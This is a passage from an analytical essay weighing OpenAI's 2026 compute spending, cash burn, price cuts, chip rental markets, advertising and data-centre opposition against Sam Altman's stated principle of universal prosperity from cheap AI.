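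This motive fits badly with the principle. Plentiful compute would serve both demand and universal prosperity, but compute gives OpenAI an edge only while its competitors have less of it. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* (2026) raised a related concern, that selling AI like a utility could concentrate power among the richest providers. Altman's comparison with China in the March speech also complicates the link between infrastructure and cheap AI, because he thought the United States led in infrastructure but China had the cheapest inference for models two generations old.

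Investors' expectations explain OpenAI's message better than they explain its spending. Altman brought up things that "look weird" when his interviewer asked what OpenAI was doing with $110 billion of new funding. In 2024, Axios had interpreted "The Intelligence Age" as telling investors to stop worrying about the next quarter because the eventual payoff would be so large. But by the end of April 2026 many investors were worried that OpenAI was spending too much, so a chief executive who only wanted to calm shareholders might have promised to buy less. SoftBank's shares fell 10% after the report of missed targets, though the technology analyst Gene Munster thought people were "over-analyzing" it (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*).

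Altman's personal finances don't settle the matter either. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reported that he told Vanity Fair OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls". He also discussed his lack of equity in the company. This counts against the crude theory that he wrote the principle to make his own shares more valuable. But he can still want OpenAI to win, and the company needs investors whether or not he is one.

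### Sincere and self-serving

A reason is sincere if the person giving it believes it, and self-serving if that person benefits when others accept it. Many reasons are both. A dentist who recommends a check-up every six months may firmly believe in the advice, follow it, and earn a good living from it. The risk is that the dentist has never looked hard for evidence that yearly check-ups are enough.

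Altman described both OpenAI's interest and the public's in one sentence at the BlackRock summit. If OpenAI doesn't have enough compute, he said, "we either can't sell it" or the price rises and AI "kind of goes to rich people". More compute would help with both problems, so he didn't have to choose between the two interests. His priorities would become clearer if they conflicted, for example if lower prices brought people more AI but left OpenAI with less money.

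Altman's best defence is that he published his argument about access before Stargate, repeated it for more than a year and a half, and ran the company in a way that partly fits it. Roughly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went on serving people who paid nothing. A company that cared only about profit might have given less away and kept its scarce chips for businesses. OpenAI does benefit from free users, who may subscribe later or see ads, but it could have found safer ways to make money.

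The critics' best argument is that Altman's belief made little difference, even if he was sincere. Other large technology companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI without a principle of universal prosperity, and demand and competition would have given OpenAI strong reasons to do the same. Most of OpenAI's purchases make sense without the belief, but the company needs the demand to pay for them.

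That argument is persuasive about the total amount of compute, but less so about the free service and the choice to design a chip for cheap inference, where a concern for wide access could have decided a close call. But "driven by our fundamental belief" is a claim about the purchases, and the record supports only the weaker claim that Altman held the belief and that it favored the same course as OpenAI's commercial interests.

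### What Altman said afterwards

Altman does not appear to have answered The Decoder directly. He had written in the post that it was "very fair to critique us on every decision". In an August interview with Colossus, he discussed the early decision to buy compute "at a scale nobody thought was rational", a phrase from the interview notes.

Altman came closest to a concession in October, when he said in the Cheeky Pint interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) that the AI field had not "done a great job of explaining" why the technology's possible harms are worth accepting. He imagined a listener who welcomes cheaper goods and medical advice but expects to have no job and no control over the future. Altman was talking about AI in general, and he treated the problem mainly as a failure to explain. But the listener is partly worried about who will hold power, and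 a better explanation might not remove that worry.

The interview's title is also relevant to competition between providers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, welcomed Altman's case against a single superintelligence and linked it to OpenAI's vision of a trillion AIs. But having many AIs doesn't guarantee many suppliers, since one company could run them all in its own data centres.

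## May to December 2026: spending and prices after the principle

In the seven months after Altman published the principles, OpenAI planned more infrastructure, burned cash much faster than it had forecast and cut its prices. Some voters also opposed its data centres.

### A bigger plan

Financial documents leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron show how OpenAI spent its money in 2025, the year it signed most of its compute deals. TechSpot reported that revenue grew from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion and the operating loss from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on providing its services, and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing.

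Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the research money, probably mostly for computing. That is more than OpenAI spent serving all its customers. In 2025 OpenAI seems to have used more of its compute to develop models than to run them for users, though the research may produce better AI for everyone later.

In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, noted that this was about 43% more than the target OpenAI had given investors in February. The February figure covered only "compute", so part of the increase may come from a broader definition. If the two figures are comparable, OpenAI had reversed its earlier cut to planned spending. The new plan averages $171 billion a year, close to the $175 billion a year implied by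 the $1.4 trillion over eight years that Altman had announced in November 2025.

Most of this spending is still to come. *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) put OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, which would leave about $200 billion a year for 2027 to 2030.

OpenAI also expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the five years, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. It can spend more and burn less because partners finance much of the construction. If a partner borrowed $50 billion to build a gigawatt of capacity and rented it to OpenAI for $12 billion a year, OpenAI's cash burn in the first year would include only the $12 billion. The forecast also relies on revenue growing by about 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to the $350 billion OpenAI projected for 2030.

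### Burning cash sooner

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's burn for the year would be roughly 80% higher than the company had forecast. A Chinese summary of the report, 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), puts first-quarter burn at $3.7 billion, which implies about $41 billion over the other three quarters. The summary attributes the burn mainly to compute contracts and hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

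The change is much smaller over two years. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an investment note from the research firm PitchBook, reports that in February OpenAI projected it would burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so if 2027 goes as planned, OpenAI has mostly shifted cash burn from 2027 to 2026.

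OpenAI expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If it also burns $40 billion in cash in 2027, it would spend around $145 billion that year, compared with about $80 billion in 2026.

OpenAI's third-quarter results gave it some reason for confidence. Revenue reached $10 billion, and the adjusted operating loss, which excludes staff pay in shares, grew much more slowly than revenue.

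| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | about $7 billion | $1.22 |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| July to September | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

Growth then appears to have stalled. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). If OpenAI starts 2027 at that rate, it will have to grow by about 12% every month to take in $105 billion over the year, which would bring its annualized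 revenue to roughly $190 billion by December.

The forecast could still be right despite two flat months, since revenue had grown by almost half in the previous quarter. But OpenAI has to pay for much of its compute whether or not the customers arrive, the worry the Wall Street Journal attributed to Friar in April.

Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI was still trying to complete a scaled-back funding round of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to decide. It also postponed its stock-market listing to 2027. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. However, it held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to last about two years at the projected rate of cash use.

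OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, needed much less help from investors. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported almost $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion on the measure that includes staff shares. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but that can't explain such a large gap in losses. Anthropic's results show that a company can develop leading models without losing a dollar for every dollar it earns, but not that it could also provide free AI to hundreds of millions of people.

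### Who paid for the price cuts

At a conference in June, Brockman said AI prices would keep falling in the long run but he expected no "massive shift in the short term", according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He also thought the most capable AI would always be the most expensive tier. By November, Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", along with new models and AI agents, in a report published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

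These cuts are important evidence for the prosperity argument because they are the step Altman left out in April. They also came after a lull in Zhu's price index, where the typical price at constant capability fell in 2025 but not in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI could afford lower prices if its models had become cheaper to run. Otherwise it would have to accept a thinner margin or use investors' money to sell below cost. Its gross margin should help distinguish between these explanations. Rolfes puts the margin at 33%, which means OpenAI spends 67 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. Cutting every price by 20% would lower the margin to 16% if costs stayed the same, but leave it at 33% if costs also fell by 20%. If OpenAI cut prices by more than a third without reducing its costs, it would lose money on the average request.

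OpenAI has not published its gross margin for the months of the cuts, and even the figures for 2025 conflict. The leaked documents imply a margin of about 43%, up from 28% in 2024, whereas Sevilla and colleagues had estimated a fall from about 40% to 30%. Different accounting may explain part of the gap. A 33% margin on $13.07 billion of revenue implies about $8.8 billion in running costs, which matches Sevilla and colleagues' figures for inference in 2025, but the documents show only $7.5 billion. OpenAI may have recorded some of the compute for free users under another heading, such as sales and marketing, which grew fivefold that year.

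The third-quarter results suggest, indirectly, that lower running costs or better use of existing chips probably paid for some of OpenAI's price cuts. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and total adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. The company's loss per dollar of revenue fell, but it would probably have risen if OpenAI had sold the extra AI far below cost. Investors still covered 52 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent in the third quarter, and without their money it would have had to charge more or do less research.

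Competition is the best explanation for the timing. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter, and Rolfes gives Anthropic 40% of business spending on language models in early 2026, compared with OpenAI's 27%. Some large customers were also resisting token-based prices and demanding clearer returns, according to TechSpot. The pressure to keep customers gave OpenAI a reason to cut prices, whatever it believed about universal prosperity.

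This is good for users, and it makes the third step in Altman's argument, that cheaper infrastructure leads to cheaper AI, look stronger than it did in April. But that step still seems to depend on competition.

The cuts also fit Altman's claim that lower prices lead to much more use. Revenue grew by almost half even though each unit of AI cost less, so customers must have bought much more of it. But OpenAI released better models in the same months, and some customers would have bought more even at the old prices. At the June conference, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, said that businesses' demand for AI was "outrunning the efficiency improvements". He expected them to respond by using the most expensive models to manage and review work done mostly by cheaper ones.

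OpenAI will find it hard to keep passing its savings on to customers if it wants to stop losing money. On Rolfes's estimates, it would break even at $30 billion of annual revenue with a gross margin of 54%. To reach that margin at current prices, it would have to cut its running costs by 31%, from 67 cents per dollar of revenue to 46 cents. If it also halved its prices and sold twice as much, costs per unit would have to fall by 66%. At $100 billion of revenue, a 42% margin would be enough. But OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion on $105 billion of revenue in 2027, so it must be planning lower margins or much higher spending than Rolfes assumed.

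Rolfes also estimates that Anthropic can run its models at scale for a third to a quarter of OpenAI's cost, because it uses chips from several suppliers while OpenAI depends heavily on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. This is an outside estimate, since neither company publishes its cost per token. If it is even roughly right, OpenAI committed to the most compute without getting the cheapest. That would support Altman's plan for OpenAI to design its own chips, but not the idea that buying on a huge scale is enough to lower costs.

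### Chip rents fall, but not for everyone

For most of 2026, a company that wanted to rent Nvidia's best chips for less than three years could hardly find any. Large AI labs and cloud companies had tied up nearly all new capacity in contracts lasting as long as five years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). A rush to buy compute can therefore make AI less accessible in the short run. OpenAI was among the largest buyers, and the smaller labs that missed out were potential competitors.

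The chip rental market began to change in November. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) collected figures from The Information, SemiAnalysis, the rental platform Ornn and the startup Featherless AI. The figures vary widely, partly because they cover different chips and contracts. The B200, B300 and GB300 all belong to Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips.

| What customers rent | Change in price | Reported by |
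|---|---|---|
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, for several years | Down 30–40% within weeks | The Information |
| B300 and GB300, on contract | Down 10% in November | SemiAnalysis |
| B200 and B300, for three to five years | 20% below October's average | Featherless AI |
| B200, by the hour | Down 8.8% from 8 to 24 November | Ornn |
| Small Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | From about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12 | SemiAnalysis |
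| Large, tightly connected clusters | Still rising | Musk |

Musk argued that there were now two markets, with rents falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). His company SpaceX rents out chips, so he had an interest in saying that demand for large clusters remained strong. But the distinction is plausible, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while a provider can answer users' requests on much smaller groups. If so, rents were falling in the part of the market that matters more for the price of everyday AI.

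New supply seems to have caused much of the fall. SemiAnalysis pointed to more than 600 megawatts from a programme run by Nvidia and its partners, 3 gigawatts that SpaceX was building, and about 300 megawatts that owners had planned to rent to overseas customers before a new American export rule. Together these come to less than 4 gigawatts, much of which won't come online until 2027. The new supply could move prices partly because long contracts had left so little other capacity to rent.

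Weaker demand may have contributed too. 财联社 also blamed higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which leave companies with nowhere to put new chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved for themselves. Brockman had predicted in June that there would never be enough compute to meet demand. He still looked right about the largest clusters, but chips were no longer scarce for every kind of work.

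November's prices are some of the best evidence so far that building more can make compute cheaper. But prices would also fall if companies built too much, and their investors would then lose money. If rents keep falling, cloud companies will earn less from each chip and may order fewer, so part of the saving could be temporary.

OpenAI may benefit less than its smaller rivals. It has already committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on cloud services over many years, which protects it from shortages. But unless those contracts let the price fall with the market as chips get cheaper, OpenAI will keep paying the older rates under them, while a startup that signs in December pays 20% less than it would have in October.

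OpenAI's custom chip, developed with Broadcom, could lower its costs whatever happens to rents, but had not done so by December. Rolfes, who calls the chip Titan, wrote in June that production was due in the second half of 2026, with no savings before 2027. Later reports call OpenAI's chip Jalapeño. In December, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install Jalapeño chips in a data centre owned by SB Energy, its partner on a huge site in Ohio. The project therefore still seemed to be adding to OpenAI's costs in 2026. In Rolfes's optimistic scenario, the chip ships and helps to raise OpenAI's gross margin to 45%, which would mean that OpenAI kept much of the saving instead of passing it all on to users.

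### About $3 of compute a year

In June, OpenAI published a plan in which Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, restated its goals. They wanted everyone to have AI "to use as much as they need" and promised "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They made affordability part of what they called the central question for the company, which was a clearer commitment to users than Altman had made in April. But they did not mention data centres or compute, so they did not explain how OpenAI would make AI affordable.

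Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s, and acknowledged that its benefits had reached people unevenly. Private power companies left most farms without electricity until the federal government began lending money for rural power lines in the 1930s. Electricity had become cheap to generate long before, but connecting a remote farm still cost more than a company could expect to earn from it.

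Rolfes's note allows a rough estimate of how much AI people got for free. He puts the cost of serving ChatGPT's non-paying users at about $2.9 billion for 910 million people, or about $3.20 each. He doesn't give a period, but a year seems likely. His user count is slightly too high, because elsewhere he gives a total of 905 million weekly users, including 55 million subscribers. With 850 million free users, the cost is about $3.40 each. If half of the $8.8 billion that OpenAI apparently spent on inference in 2025 went on free users, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, it would be about $5.20 each.

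These figures are all averages, and many people use ChatGPT only occasionally. Still, $3.20 a year is 27 cents a month. At July's list prices, $3.20 would buy about two million words of output from GPT-5.6 Luna, or 5,500 words a day for a year. It would buy about 550 words a day from the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra, roughly one long answer. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, so the money would go further, but users' prompts and hidden reasoning tokens would also use some of it.

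That is enough to help someone write letters, study for an exam or understand a medical bill. It is valuable to people who could not otherwise pay for it, but it is hard to describe as "a lot of compute", especially for people who are supposed to use it to create new value. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. If OpenAI spent only half of that on compute, the subscriber would get more than 35 times as much compute as the average free user.

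The gap is probably wider for AI agents, which can work on a task for a long time without a person guiding each step. Brockman estimated in June that perhaps 10 to 20 million people used them. ChatGPT had "like a billion users", he said, "but we haven't brought the agentic power there yet". By his numbers, agents had 1 to 2% as many users as ChatGPT. This supports Altman's view that OpenAI needs far more compute to give everyone powerful AI. It also means that two months after Altman published the principle, OpenAI had yet to offer most people the kind of AI he expected to bring prosperity.

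The cost of compute can also limit which products OpenAI offers. TechSpot linked the expense of running AI at scale to OpenAI's decision to drop several projects, including its video model Sora, which it shut down earlier in the year. The company then focused more on products for developers and businesses.

Rolfes estimates that OpenAI would have to charge subscribers an average of about $80 a month to break even, four times the price of Plus. He divides all of the company's spending, including research, among its subscribers, so the estimate shows how far OpenAI is from making a profit rather than what it costs to serve a subscriber. A company that did no research could run the same models for much less than $80 a month per subscriber.

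### Advertising as a way to pay

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, and within about six weeks their annualized revenue had reached $100 million. In May it opened its ad-buying system to all American advertisers. It projected advertising revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030.

Ad revenue of $100 million a year would cover only about 3% of the free service's estimated $2.9 billion cost. Revenue of $2.5 billion would cover most of it and make free access much safer, because OpenAI could keep it going even if investors lost patience. In this respect, advertising serves the principle better than a larger subsidy would.

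The 2030 target is far more doubtful. Rolfes notes that Google took about 17 years to reach $100 billion in annual advertising revenue and Meta about 15, and each had more than three billion monthly users by then. If OpenAI had two billion free users in 2030, it would need to earn $50 from each of them to meet the target. With that revenue it could give them many times more compute than it does now, but it would also have a strong reason to favour the users whom advertisers pay most to reach. Those are mostly people with money to spend, while the principle is supposed to help everyone.

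Even a generous free service might not include the most capable models. In their November proposal for limits on superintelligence, Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to prove that they had enough safeguards before each increase in capability. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. If companies did adopt such limits, OpenAI would have less reason to buy compute for training more powerful models. It would still have reason to buy compute to serve more people, so the limits could bring its spending closer to the reason Altman gave for it.

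### "Clearly, people hate data centers"

OpenAI's plan also depends on people who live where it wants to build. In a Gallup poll released in May, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed them. Osmonbekov reported that local resistance had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion. By July, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on new data centres.

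People's main worry about data centres is their electricity bills, along with water, noise and strain on local services. The worry about bills has some basis, because a power company that builds new lines and plants for a data centre may recover part of the cost from all its customers. Households then pay for infrastructure that mostly serves somebody else, and may keep paying if the developer cancels the project.

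Altman acknowledged the problem in an August interview with Time. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he said. But Sachin Katti, the executive in charge of OpenAI's compute, told the magazine, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more." That month the company agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts of capacity in southern Ohio, almost as much as its original target for the whole United States.

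In November, voters made that harder by siding against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Seetharaman (2026) in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centers*. Texas, Georgia and Ohio also elected Democratic governors who had promised to pause permits for new data centres. OpenAI has major projects in all three states, including its main Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

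Most of these voters did not reject every data centre. In Sunbury, Ohio, 79% voted to ban those above 25 megawatts, which would still allow smaller ones. Grove City voters chose to hold a public vote on each large project. In Perry, 87% voted to require big developers seeking tax breaks to post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, concluded that voters wanted to set terms for the buildout, not to end it. That is a fair reading of the Perry and Grove City votes, but Sunbury's size limit rules out the gigawatt sites that OpenAI wants.

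### What OpenAI offered the neighbours

Two days after the election, OpenAI published its National Community Compact, which it had been working on since August. The company promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment its sites need, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins so that other customers would not have to pay for a cancelled project. It also said it would show residents its construction plans and stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing new sites, except to protect proprietary information.

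OpenAI also started calling its data centres "compute campuses". "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," the brand strategist Allen Adamson said in Sataua (2026), *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*. Unlike the new name, the financial guarantees might keep electricity bills from rising.

Paying for local power and grid equipment should have little effect on the price of AI. A gigawatt of capacity running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $880 million at ten cents each. If building it costs $50 billion and the equipment lasts five years, construction adds $10 billion a year. Even if the new commitments raised the electricity bill by a quarter, the total annual cost would rise by about 2%.

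Friar estimates that a gigawatt brings in about $10 billion of revenue a year, so the revenue OpenAI would lose from a year's delay is about 45 times the cost of the extra electricity in this example. The compact is therefore a sensible business decision as well as a fair one. It also weakens the argument that cheap AI requires low-cost terms from the communities that host it.

The local economic benefits are real but small relative to the investment. OpenAI and SB Energy expect the southern Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 long-term jobs, with an average salary of $80,000 according to OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. OpenAI will also add $40 million to SB Energy's existing $40 million community agreement. At Stargate's implied price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 8 gigawatts would cost about $400 billion, or $160 million for each long-term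 job. Local tax revenue could matter more to residents than the jobs, but only if officials don't give most of it away to attract the project.

Lehane argued that the sites would provide lasting work because their hardware needs updating every three to five years. That helps technicians in Ohio, but it also means that even after OpenAI has built all the capacity it wants, it will have to keep buying new chips to maintain it, and users or investors will have to pay for them.

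The compact's main weakness is that OpenAI promised to pay power and grid costs only for campuses it "owns and operates", as Gioino reported. Partners such as Oracle build and own much of the infrastructure that OpenAI uses. OpenAI's January promise sounded broader. The company said that its Stargate data centres would not raise local electricity prices and that each site would get its own plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices*.

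Demonstrators in Saline, Michigan, protested in July against a data centre that the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI. If OpenAI only rents the computing there, the compact's promise on electricity would not cover the site, even though its chips would process the same ChatGPT requests as chips on a campus OpenAI owns. Residents would need a similar commitment from the owner, or state rules for every developer.
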